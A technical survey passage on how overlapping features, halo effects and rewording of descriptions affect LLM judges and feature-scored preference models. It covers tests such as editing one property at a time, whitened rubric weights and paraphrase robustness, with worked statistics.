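Both measures understate overlap if the scores are noisy, because random errors lower every correlation. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure from psychology that allows for this, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT). It is the average correlation between questions about different features, divided by the average correlation between questions about the same feature. Calculating it requires several questions for each feature. Suppose two wordings of the readability question correlate at 0.7, two wordings of the easy-to-understand question also correlate at 0.7, and the average correlation across the two features is 0.65. The ratio is 0.93, above the usual limit of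 0.85, so the features are nearly the same, even though a correlation of 0.65 looks moderate on its own.

### Same meaning, same responses or same impression?

None of these statistics reveals why two features overlap. That takes a separate test for each cause:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The descriptions mean the same | Ask people to write a response that is high on one feature and low on the other | They can't, or they disagree about which response is which |
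| The properties go together in responses | Collect or write responses that have one property without the other, and score them | The correlation mostly disappears |
| The scorer has a halo | Edit a response so that only one property changes, and score it on every feature | Scores on unrelated features change too |

Auto-Rubric's coding rate compares the wording of the descriptions, which takes less work than asking people to write responses. But descriptions with similar wording can mean different things, as "too long" and "not long enough" do.

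For length and detail, the second test could compare a long response padded with empty phrases with a short, dense table of figures. If the scorer gives the table a high score for detail and the padded response a low one, it is scoring detail separately from length. The correlation between the two features in the training data then comes from how people and language models usually write. Both features can stay on the list, but their separate weights will be imprecise until the training data includes more responses like these.

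### Responses edited on one feature only

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the editing test on a large scale. They had noticed that GPT-3.5's ratings of summaries correlated more strongly across criteria than human ratings did. Its ratings on one criterion sometimes matched human ratings on a different criterion better than human ratings on the same criterion.

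They took 1,000 good texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, and edited each in 18 ways, with GPT-4 making most of the edits. Each edit was meant to damage one aspect of quality. For example, a summary of a chat might report that other brands of tablet are better than Apple. The edited version calls Apple the best brand, which contradicts the chat but is still grammatical. GPT-3.5 then rated the original and edited texts on 11 criteria, one at a time, from 1 to 5. The originals scored around 5, so the largest possible drop was about 4 points. The table gives the average drop for four of the edits on six of the criteria.

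| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | No contradictions | No unsupported content | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| Extra details not in the source | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
| One sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

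The conflicting fact lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points, about three quarters as much as it lowered the score it was designed to damage. Nothing was wrong with the grammar, so this is strong evidence of a halo effect. Spelling mistakes had less effect on the criteria they weren't meant to damage, and extra details had less still. The extra details did lower the simplicity score by 1.10 points, but that may be fair, because more detail makes a text more complicated.

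Deleting a sentence barely changed any score, including informativeness. A correlation matrix can't reveal this kind of failure, where the score doesn't track the property it is meant to measure.

GPT-4 detected the intended damage more reliably than GPT-3.5, but it was worse at keeping the unrelated scores unchanged. Hu and colleagues also tried telling the model to rely only on the given criterion, having it list errors before scoring, and having it check its own rating. None of these had a generally significant effect. The models are old and the texts aren't chat responses, so the halo may be a different size in a current scorer, but a developer can easily repeat the test.

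For a 13-feature list, a developer could take 50 responses and make one edit per feature to each. Scoring the 50 originals and 650 edited versions on every feature takes 9,100 requests, about as many as scoring 350 comparisons. The average score changes form a table with a row for each type of edit and a column for each feature. Ideally, each edit changes its own feature's score a lot and the other scores hardly at all. People need to check the edits because an edit can also change a second feature. Removing detail, for example, shortens a response, so its length score should change too. In Hu and colleagues' study, four annotators judged each sampled text, and with the most detailed definitions their judgments matched the expected effects 94.4% of the time.

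Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge's verdict must change after a minimal edit to the property being judged and stay the same after an edit that leaves the property alone. Testing only the second requirement would favor a judge whose verdict never changes.

Their results also show that editing can reveal the opposite problem, a feature that should be split. They divide overclaiming into scope (how many situations a claim covers) and strength (how firmly it commits to each) and edit one at a time. All seven judges were more sensitive to the same property. A single "overclaiming" feature would therefore mix scope and strength in proportions that depend on the scorer, not on what people care about.

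### When five criteria behave like one

Feuer and colleagues found apparently extreme overlap between criteria in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four language models compared answers with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. A regression on such scores could hardly separate the effects of style and correctness.

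The judges gave all their scores in a single output, which might have made the overlap worse. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that earlier scores in an output bias later ones towards similar values. But when Feuer and colleagues had the judges score each criterion separately, the scores changed a lot while the ranking of the models stayed much the same. They conclude that joint scoring didn't cause the overlap.

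Correlations this high don't prove a halo, because a stronger model may really write answers that are more correct, more complete and better styled. The overall verdicts also don't fit the idea that one impression determines everything. The five criteria explained about 74% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only around 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Whatever DeepSeek's criterion scores had in common apparently wasn't the basis for its overall verdicts.

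To separate a halo from real quality, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared judges' scores on the same texts. Twelve language models, including versions of Claude up to Opus 4.6, scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The halo measure is the average correlation between competencies in the remainders, which are the actual scores minus the predicted ones. If a judge overrates an essay overall, the remainders for that essay will tend to be positive on all five competencies.

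The judges showed a halo on this measure, and scoring each competency in a separate request halved it. When Sunkavalli compared judges and people on the same scoring instrument, no judge had a larger halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters, although the judges' halo had at first seemed at least as large as that of trained human raters. Any preference model fitted to human ratings of separate features would thus have a similar problem with its weights.

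A developer with several scorers can use this approach by subtracting the average rating for each response and feature from each scorer's rating, then checking whether one scorer's deviations correlate across features. Unlike with editing responses, an impression that all the scorers share would count as real quality.

### The symptom in the CPM's weights

Overlap often first becomes visible in the fitted weights, which change more than the preferences behind them could. The two versions of the CPM used the same dataset and feature descriptions, yet some of their weights are very different:

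| Feature | Weight, GPT-3.5 | Weight, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| easy-to-understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| fail-to-consider-context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| enough-detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |

Across all 14 inputs, the rank correlation between the two sets of weights is only 0.27, which chance could easily produce with so few inputs. This is weak support for Go and colleagues' description of the order of the weights as generally consistent except for a few features, although the description is true of detail and factuality.

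Readability and easy-to-understand look nearly identical, but their weights sum to 0.253 with GPT-3.5 and 0.004 with Flan-T5, so the regression did not just divide a fixed total between them differently. Readability's weight moved by 0.30, which also seems too large a change to come from random variation in the training sample. With about 10,000 comparisons, the weight of a feature unrelated to the others has a standard error of roughly 0.02, and a VIF of 5.3 would raise that to about 0.05.

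A more plausible explanation is that a different feature captures overall response quality for each scorer, perhaps helpfulness for GPT-3.5 and fail-to-consider-context for Flan-T5. The readability weight then reflects only how readability affects preferences between responses of similar overall quality, and that effect could easily be negative. For example, people may prefer the slightly more technical of two equally good answers.

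The 14 weights sum to 1.28 with GPT-3.5 and 1.31 with Flan-T5, so a response that is one standard deviation better on every feature gains almost the same amount with either model. This could be a coincidence, but it fits the explanation that a shared impression influences most of the ratings, and that the regression can measure the total effect of that impression much better than it can divide the effect among the features.

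### Why fitted weights protect accuracy but not interpretation

Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 and people care about both equally, each with a true weight of 0.2. An unlucky sample gives fitted weights of 0.35 and 0.05. Someone reading the fitted weights would conclude that the first feature matters seven times as much as the second. But the preference scores from the true and fitted weights have a correlation of 0.99, so the two models almost always pick the same response. The division of weight affects the choice only when the two features favor different responses, which rarely happens.

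Redundant features do little harm to a fitted model's accuracy, but they make its weights hard to interpret. They also make manual changes less effective, because setting one feature's weight to zero leaves much of its effect in place if an overlapping feature stays on the list. An L1 penalty doesn't show which of two overlapping features people care about.

Overlapping features leave the preference model's accuracy intact only while they keep their usual relationship. If two such features have weights of 0.5 and −0.1, a language model in training can raise its score by increasing the first and decreasing the second, even though people want more of both. Such responses may be too rare in the training comparisons to show that the negative weight is wrong.

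When people set the weights by hand, redundant features can make the score less accurate straight away. Suppose a developer wants accuracy, clarity and detail to count equally but gives equal weights to four features, two of which measure clarity. Clarity now makes up half of the score instead of a third. An unweighted average like the one for Apertus 1.5 can't correct this, because its weights aren't fitted to people's choices. Rubrics written for a single prompt usually have the same problem, since their weights aren't fitted either.

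### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, designed Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) to add criteria to such a rubric without counting the same quality several times. All the criteria are yes-or-no and specific to one prompt. The procedure is:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
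2. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, the language model splits it into narrower ones.
3. One filter removes any criterion that favors a response from the small model Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o. Another has a language model remove criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. Splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected more than a set number of proposals, 15 in the main experiments.
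5. Each remaining criterion gets a weight that depends on how strongly it correlates with the others.

A criterion like "explains the causes" may be true of seven responses out of eight, so it does little to separate them. Splitting it could produce criteria about particular causes that only some responses mention. On average, rubrics grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The weights come from a bound on how often the rubric picks the wrong response. In the underlying model, each criterion's verdict on a pair consists of a signal pointing to the better response plus noise. μ lists the strength of the signals, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and w lists the weights. The weighted sum of the verdicts then has an average of w·μ in the right direction and a variance of wᵀΣw. The rubric makes an error only when the noise outweighs the signal, so for noise without heavy tails,

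probability of an error ≤ exp(−½ (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

A good set of weights makes the fraction large. If there are m criteria with equal weights, equal signals μ, equal noise variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between the noise of every pair, the fraction becomes

(μ² / σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the number of uncorrelated criteria that would be as useful as the m criteria on the list. If the listed criteria are themselves uncorrelated, this number is m. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 criteria are only as useful as 1.9 uncorrelated ones, and adding more criteria can't raise this number above 2.

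If μ were known, the best weights would be proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Estimating μ requires labelled comparisons, which Shen and colleagues assume are unavailable. They instead use whitened weights, proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a vector of ones. Whitening transforms the criteria into uncorrelated quantities with equal variance, and the method then weights those equally. Criteria that overlap with many others get smaller weights.

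The theory requires the covariance of the noise, but without labels the method can only estimate the covariance of the scores, which includes the signal. Two criteria with unrelated errors will still agree often if both are good at recognizing the better response. If the signal in each were as strong as the noise, their scores would correlate at 0.5. Whitening treats this agreement as redundancy too, and reduces their weights relative to a criterion whose scores are only noise.

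### What did it achieve?

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on two benchmarks. In JudgeBench, a judge picks the better of two responses to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) contains about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The same model wrote and applied the criteria. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Criteria | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | PPE, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
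|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written without sight of responses | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sight of responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria written without seeing any responses did worse than no criteria, and on JudgeBench they did worse than guessing. Ties may be part of the reason, because a response wins only if its rubric total is higher, and two decent responses can easily satisfy the same generic criteria.

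With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, showing sample responses to the model that writes the criteria adds 23.9 points over criteria written without them. Splitting and filtering add 3.2 points, and whitening adds another 3.3. The main results used four samples from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With samples from GPT-4o alone, accuracy with whitened weights fell from 73.3% to 62.3%.

Shen and colleagues used only the 350 JudgeBench pairs where GPT-4o wrote both responses, so the gain from whitening amounts to about 12 pairs. The main results are also slightly inflated because they use a stopping threshold of 15, which gave the highest accuracy of the four tried on this benchmark. Still, whitened weights beat equal weights at all four thresholds, by 2.8 to 6.8 points. PPE is better evidence because it is much larger. Whitening gained 2.5 points there with GPT-4o and 2.7 with Llama, which is far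 too much to be chance.

The filter based on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B relies on the stronger model's response being better. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. If the weaker model gives shorter answers, the filter could remove a criterion for brevity that people care about. In such cases, they recommend switching the filter off or comparing several strong models. Their ablations cover only the stopping threshold and the source of the samples, so it isn't clear how much either filter contributes.

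A fixed feature list doesn't need this filter or whitened weights if there are enough comparisons for a good fit. The advice to split broad features still applies. If nearly every response gets an 8 or a 9 for relevance, that feature distinguishes the responses in few comparisons. A narrower feature, such as "answers every part of the question", might distinguish them in more.

### Three criteria, two of them nearly the same

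This example shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Suppose three criteria are equally informative, each with a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The noise in the first two has a correlation of 0.9, and the third's noise is uncorrelated with either. The last column assumes normally distributed noise.

| Method | Weights | (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1 | 1.88 | 8.5% |
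| Whitened weights | 0.73, 0.73, 1 | 2.00 | 7.9% |
| Drop one of the pair | 1, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 7.9% |
| Best possible weights | 0.53, 0.53, 1 | 2.05 | 7.6% |

For equal weights, w·μ is 3. The separate criteria contribute 3 to the variance and the overlap adds 2 × 0.9, for a total of 4.8. Dividing the square of w·μ by the variance gives 9 / 4.8, or 1.88. The error bound is 39%, far above the actual error rate of 8.5%, so the bound is useful for comparing weights but not for predicting accuracy.

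All four methods perform similarly. The best weights do slightly better than dropping a criterion because combining two ratings of nearly the same thing reduces noise a little. The loss from one near-copy is less than a percentage point here, even with the worst method, and dropping the copy recovers most of that loss without matrix algebra.

The differences grow with more copies. Suppose there are five criteria correlated at 0.9 with each other, plus the unrelated one. Equal weights now give a value of 1.50 and an error rate of 11.0%. Whitening raises the value to 1.85, but keeping one of the five gives 2.00, as before. Whitening reduces each copy's weight, but not enough to fully offset the number of copies. In this example, a developer who can recognize the copies does better by removing four of them than by relying on whitening.

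Whitening also can't identify a useless criterion. If three criteria are unrelated, and two have a signal of 1 while the third has none, whitening weights all three equally. This gives a value of 1.33, compared with 2.00 without the useless criterion.

### Comparing criteria by the responses they accept

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares criteria by how they apply to responses, rather than by their meaning as RRD's redundancy filter does. It trains a language model to write rubrics for individual prompts, without human preferences. For each prompt, the model writes eight rubrics, and a second model writes a response to fit each one. A judge then checks every response against every criterion.

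Each criterion gets a row of yes-or-no verdicts, one per response, which the paper calls its activation fingerprint. If two criteria in the same rubric both get a yes for responses 1, 3 and 4 and a no for the rest, the method treats them as redundant, even if their wording is very different. A criterion's redundancy score is the number of other criteria in its rubric with the same fingerprint, divided by the total number of criteria. Training subtracts a tenth of that score from the criterion's reward. Other parts of the reward favor criteria whose verdicts vary across responses, and also favor rubrics whose responses do well under the other rubrics.

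On 700 prompts with expert-written rubrics, the trained 8-billion-parameter model's rubrics agreed with the expert rubric on which of two responses was better 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.0% for GPT-5.2's rubrics. Before training, the model's rubrics agreed 40.3% of the time. The redundancy penalty is one of four parts of the reward, so these figures don't show how much it helped. The trained model's rubrics were also about twice as long as GPT-5.2's.

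With only eight responses, unrelated criteria can have the same fingerprint by chance. This happens about 0.4% of the time if each of two criteria accepts half of the responses, but about 20% of the time if each accepts 90%, because both will often accept all eight. The method can also miss near-copies, since criteria that disagree on a single response count as distinct.

For a fixed feature list, a developer can use far more responses, and can correlate scores from 1 to 10 instead of looking for exact matches. But if every response in the sample is polite and clear, features for politeness and clarity may look interchangeable. A few rude but clear responses would separate them.

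## How much do results change when a feature is reworded?

A developer can describe a feature such as readability to the scorer in many reasonable ways. If two descriptions of the same feature lead to different weights or different choices between responses, part of the result comes from the wording rather than people's preferences.

### The CPM paraphrase test

Go and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the descriptions of all 13 features, including the phrases at the ends of the scales. With Flan-T5 as the scorer, the reworded list had a best-of-16 win rate of 71.7% on HH-RLHF (standard error 2.3 points, five trials), compared with 74.2% (standard error 3.4) for the original list. They report that the difference is not statistically significant and conclude that the CPM is fairly robust to the choice of prompt.

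The drop is 2.5 points. If the two sets of trials are independent, its standard error is √(3.4² + 2.3²), or 4.1 points, so the 95% interval for the change runs from −10.5 to +5.5 points. A loss of 10.5 points would erase about two thirds of the original CPM's lead over the standard preference model. A non-significant difference in such a small test therefore doesn't show that the results are stable. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about seven times as many trials.

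The test does show that the CPM's advantage doesn't depend on the original wording of the features. With the reworded list, the CPM still scored 12.9 points above the standard model's 58.8%, a gap of more than three standard errors.

Win rate is also an imprecise measure of stability, because two versions of a CPM could pick different responses to most prompts and still have the same win rate. Measuring preference accuracy would show whether the reworded model still predicts people's choices, and giving both versions the same 16 responses would show how often they pick the same one.

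The paraphrases themselves vary a lot in how much they change:

| Feature | Original description | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| biased | is biased or one-sided | presents an objective and impartial perspective |
| too-long | is too long | is concise and avoids unnecessary length |
| repetitive | is repetitive | avoids unnecessary repetition |
| specificity | is specific enough | is detailed and precise |
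| factuality | is factually correct | is based on accurate and verifiable information |
| enough-detail | provides enough detail to be helpful | provides a sufficient level of detail to be helpful |

The first three paraphrases reverse the statement but keep 10 as the good end of the scale. This makes a scorer less likely to read the scale backwards, so these three features may have become easier to score. That could hide losses on other features.

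The rewording changed the meaning of specificity and factuality. Specificity became "detailed and precise", which is close to the enough-detail feature. Factuality became a matter of whether a statement is verifiable, but a correct statement about someone's private life may not be. The enough-detail description barely changed, and the one for individual preferences changed only at one end of its scale. The 2.5-point drop is thus the net effect of 13 edits of very different sizes, all from a single set of paraphrases.

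Go and colleagues also don't say whether they refitted the weights for the new descriptions. Refitting can undo some of the effects of rewording.

### What the combiner can absorb

Suppose a new description makes the scorer stricter, so every response scores 2 points lower on that feature. The combiner uses only the differences between responses' scores, so its predictions don't change, even with the old weights.

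A new description can also shrink the gaps between scores. If two responses used to get 4 and 8 and now get 5 and 7, the feature has half its previous influence. Standardising the new scores fixes this. If new score = a + b × old score, with b above zero, then

(new score − new average) / new standard deviation = (old score − old average) / old standard deviation

so the standardised scores are exactly what they were before. In practice, scorers give whole numbers, and squeezing ten values into five creates ties that no rescaling can break.

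| Effect of the new wording | Old standardisation and weights | New standardisation, old weights | New standardisation and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score falls by 2 | No change | No change | No change |
| Every gap halves | Feature counts half as much | No change | No change |
| The scale runs backwards | Feature counts in the wrong direction | Feature counts in the wrong direction | No change |
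| Order stays the same, but some gaps shrink more than others | Some predictions change | Some predictions change | Partly repaired |
| Some responses swap places | Predictions change | Predictions change | Predictions change, though the weights adapt |

Standardising again takes no new labels, but the scorer must rate the training responses again. With 10,000 training comparisons, that is 20,000 requests for each reworded feature.

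Swapped places are the main problem, because no choice of weight can restore an ordering that the scorer no longer provides. The effect on the final ranking depends on the correlation between the total scores under the old and new wordings. If the score differences are roughly normal and average zero, the share of pairs that the two versions rank in opposite orders is arccos(correlation) / π:

| Correlation between total score differences | Pairs ranked in opposite orders |
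|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% |
| 0.90 | 14.4% |
| 0.80 | 20.5% |

Rewording a feature can change the rankings without changing preference accuracy. If it reverses 10% of the rankings, and half of the reversals correct a mistake while the other half introduce one, accuracy stays the same. The reversals will mostly affect close pairs, but choosing the best of many good responses depends on those pairs.

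Rewording changes the total score less when features overlap, though overlap also makes weights hard to interpret. Suppose 13 features have equal weights, and the score differences from two wordings of each feature have a correlation of 0.8. If the features are unrelated, the total scores also have a correlation of 0.8, and about 20% of pairs change order. If any two features have a correlation of 0.5, the total scores have a correlation of 0.97, and only about 8% of pairs change order. The errors from rewording partly cancel, while what the features have in common adds up. This assumes that each feature's wording errors are independent of the others', but an edit to the template that all the scoring prompts share could shift many features in the same direction.

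### Strictness and noise

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model from educational testing that separates a change in strictness from a loss of information. The probability that a response gets a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(α(θ − βₖ))

Here θ is the response's underlying quality, which is the same under every wording of the prompt. Each wording has its own thresholds βₖ, which set how good a response must be to have an even chance of being rated k or higher. It also has its own α, which measures how closely the ratings follow quality.

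For example, suppose a response has a quality of 1, and a wording has an α of 2 and a threshold of 0.5 for a rating of 4. The response's chance of getting at least a 4 is σ(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = σ(1), or 73%. A stricter wording with a threshold of 1 reduces that chance to 50%. It also lowers the chance for other responses near the threshold, so the combiner can correct for much of the change. A wording with a lower α does more harm, because bad responses are rated above good ones more often.

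Choi and colleagues test seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the original prompt and three lightly edited versions that have typos, extra line breaks or synonyms for verbs and adjectives. For each version, they calculate how much the estimated quality of responses varies within each rating. They require the standard deviation of this figure across versions to be less than 10% of its mean. A judge that is equally noisy on every version would pass this check, so they also require at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to reflect real differences rather than estimation error.

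They deliberately leave out full rewrites, which they regard as new measuring instruments that need their own checks. By that standard, several of Go and colleagues' paraphrases created new features. This seems the safer view for a feature-scored preference model, and a developer who edits a feature's description should standardise its scores again and refit the weights.

### How often does a new wording change the verdict?

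*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of rewording on 25 language models used as judges. Each of its 880 items, taken from human-labelled datasets, appears with two instructions meant to ask the same thing. In one pair, one instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other asks whether it is "accurate", with small differences in how they request a yes or no.

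A judge can also contradict itself when it sees the same prompt twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore ran each instruction twice and subtracted the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across the two wordings. On coherence, for example, Claude Haiku gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% when the wording changed, so rewording cost 20.6 points of agreement. The averages across judges were:

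| Task | What the judge decides | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 3.4 points |

Models from the same developer often share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues did not count them as independent evidence. After this adjustment, only the losses for coherence and factuality were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

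The coherence task is most like feature scoring, because the judge rates a single text on a numerical scale. Much of its larger loss comes from having five possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. A 10-point scale has more boundaries for a rating to cross, so exact agreement could be lower.

However, exact agreement overstates the problem for a combiner. Most of the disagreements on coherence were of one point. In the CPM with GPT-3.5, one extra point for detail raises a response's total by 0.116, which would move a 50% prediction to about 53%. A one-point change on one feature can therefore reverse only a close decision, but with 13 reworded features, several such changes can add up.

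A judge whose ratings vary a lot at random can look deceptively stable in this kind of test. DeepSeek V4 Flash's coherence ratings agreed only 67.0% of the time when the prompt was identical and 61.6% when the wording changed. This drop of 5.4 percentage points is much smaller than Claude Haiku's, but DeepSeek's ratings are clearly less reproducible. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded results from their averages if a judge's agreement with itself was below 90%.

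They checked that both instructions in each pair used the same set of answers in the same direction, but nobody independently confirmed that the pairs mean the same thing. They had already withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its factuality instructions was to judge whether a response contained errors. A correct "no" then counted as disagreement with a correct "yes" to the usual question. Go and colleagues' reversed descriptions avoid this mistake because the scales still run in the same direction.

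JudgeSense also doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right. A judge that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings gets a perfect score.

### Does fitting make scores more stable?

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested whether fixing the interpretation of a rubric in advance protects against rewording. Their method, RULERS, has a language model turn a written rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every text in the task. The judge answers each item with 0, 1 or 2 and quotes evidence from the text. A ridge regression and a further adjustment, both fitted on 200 human-scored texts, convert the answers into a final score.

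Hong and colleagues compared the original rubric with reordered and paraphrased versions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The four datasets covered two kinds of essay, summaries, and sentences written from structured data. They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement stayed relatively stable for RULERS but tended to shift more for methods that gave the judge the raw rubric. The methods differed less on the sentences, whose rubric was short and simple.

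A method that scored each trait separately and then adjusted the final scores was also somewhat more stable than methods that gave the judge the raw rubric. This fits the argument about the combiner, because adjusting the scores can remove changes in how strictly the judge scores. But kappa exaggerates the problem for a feature-scored preference model, because it falls if a new wording lowers every score by one point, even though the order of the texts hasn't changed. Some of the instability in the raw-rubric methods may be this kind of change, which a combiner would ignore.

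A feature list is already what Hong and colleagues call locked, because the scorer gets the same description for every response. In their experiments, agreement fell on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07, when the judge reinterpreted the raw rubric each time. None of these drops is larger than 1.5 standard errors, so the evidence that locking helps is suggestive at best.

Their example of a paraphrase also shows how easily rewording can change a feature. It changes the bottom of a clarity scale from an explanation that is "confusing and impossible to follow" to writing that "completely lacks readability". Go and colleagues list easy-to-understand and readability as separate features, so this edit would bring the first closer to the second and could change the weights of both.

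*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found no style of wording that consistently raised agreement between models scoring the same items. It compared 50 judge prompts, which GPT-5 classified on six dimensions, including how the prompt describes the judge's role and whether the criteria appear as a list or as prose. Agreement between models is different from one model's stability across wordings, but the result gives developers little reason to rely on a style guide instead of a test.

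### When the scorer ignores the wording

A scorer whose ratings didn't depend on the feature description would pass any paraphrase test. This might partly explain Go and colleagues' result. Flan-T5 achieved a win rate of 70.7% with the helpfulness feature alone, close to the 71.7% for the paraphrased list, which could mean that its ratings mostly reflect overall quality, whichever feature it is asked to rate.

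In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria to test whether language-model judges follow them. They took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, each with a response and one criterion from a rubric that clinicians had written for that conversation. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote an opposite version of each criterion, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict when given the opposite version.

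Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, judged both sets of responses. Its verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for responses written by LLaMA.

| Verdict on the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's responses | LLaMA's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Not satisfied both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Satisfied both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

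In nearly all the failures, the judge marked both a criterion and its opposite "not satisfied". Some of those verdicts could be correct. If a criterion requires the right starting dose and its opposite requires a wrong one, a response that mentions no dose fails both.

The judge also gave "satisfied" verdicts too rarely for high flip rates to be possible. For Gemma's responses, 13.3% of its verdicts were "satisfied" under one set of criteria and 5.1% under the other. Even if it had never marked both a criterion and its opposite as satisfied for the same response, the verdicts would have differed in only 18.4% of cases. If the two verdicts had been unrelated, they would have differed in 17.0% of cases, almost exactly the observed rate. For LLaMA's responses, the maximum is 38.4%, and unrelated verdicts would have differed in 32.7% of cases. The judge's verdict on a criterion was therefore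 almost no help in predicting its verdict on the opposite one.

A second experiment suggests that the judge was too weak for the task. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one response that satisfied it and one that violated it. The judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of the 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%, while coin flips would give 25% for each. About 60% of its individual verdicts were correct, assuming the responses satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. These results are a good reason to test a scorer, but they don't show that current models ignore criteria.

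Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both verdicts equal weight, was between 80% and 88%. This may be partly because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. This predictability matters less for a fixed feature list, where the scorer uses the same description for both responses. If a description raises both scores equally, the difference between them stays the same.

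A developer can adapt the reversal test to a 10-point feature by swapping the ends of its scale. If 10 used to mean "very easy to read" and now means "very difficult to read", a response that got 8 should get about 3, and the two sets of scores should have a strong negative correlation. A positive correlation would suggest the scorer gives high numbers to responses it rates highly overall. It could also mean the scorer misread the reversed scale, so it is worth reading some of the responses before dropping the feature.

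### Testing several wordings of every feature

No published study appears to have tested several paraphrases of each feature in a feature-scored preference model and measured accuracy on the same held-out comparisons, with both fixed and refitted weights. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) partly addresses this. It fits a combiner to scores from several judges, then simulates the effects of a changed prompt by making the judges' scores harsher, more generous, less extreme, or uniformly higher or lower. These distortions all keep the responses in the same order, so the simulations don't cover changes in order, which a combiner can't correct.

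For a list of 13 features with 2,000 training comparisons and 1,000 held-out ones, a developer could run the full test as follows:

1. Write four paraphrases of each description, keeping the scale and the rest of the prompt the same, and ask people to confirm that each one means the same as the original.
2. Score every response under all five wordings, and score the held-out responses again with the original wording to measure random variation.
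3. Create several hundred versions of the list by picking one wording per feature at random.
4. Measure each version's preference accuracy on the same held-out comparisons, first with the original standardisation and weights, then with new standardisation, and then with refitted weights as well.
5. Count how many held-out comparisons each version ranks differently from the original list.

Scoring the five wordings takes 390,000 requests, five times as many as scoring the list once, and the repeat adds 26,000. The developer can then combine the wordings in more than a billion ways without further requests. Using the same scores, the developer can also change the wording of one feature at a time to see which descriptions affect the results most.

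Testing a reworded feature with fixed weights shows what would happen if somebody edited a description in a model already in use, while refitting the weights shows how much the finished model depends on the developer's initial wording. If accuracy falls with fixed weights but recovers after refitting, the new wording probably changed the scale or direction of the scores. If it doesn't recover, the new scores contain less information about what people prefer.

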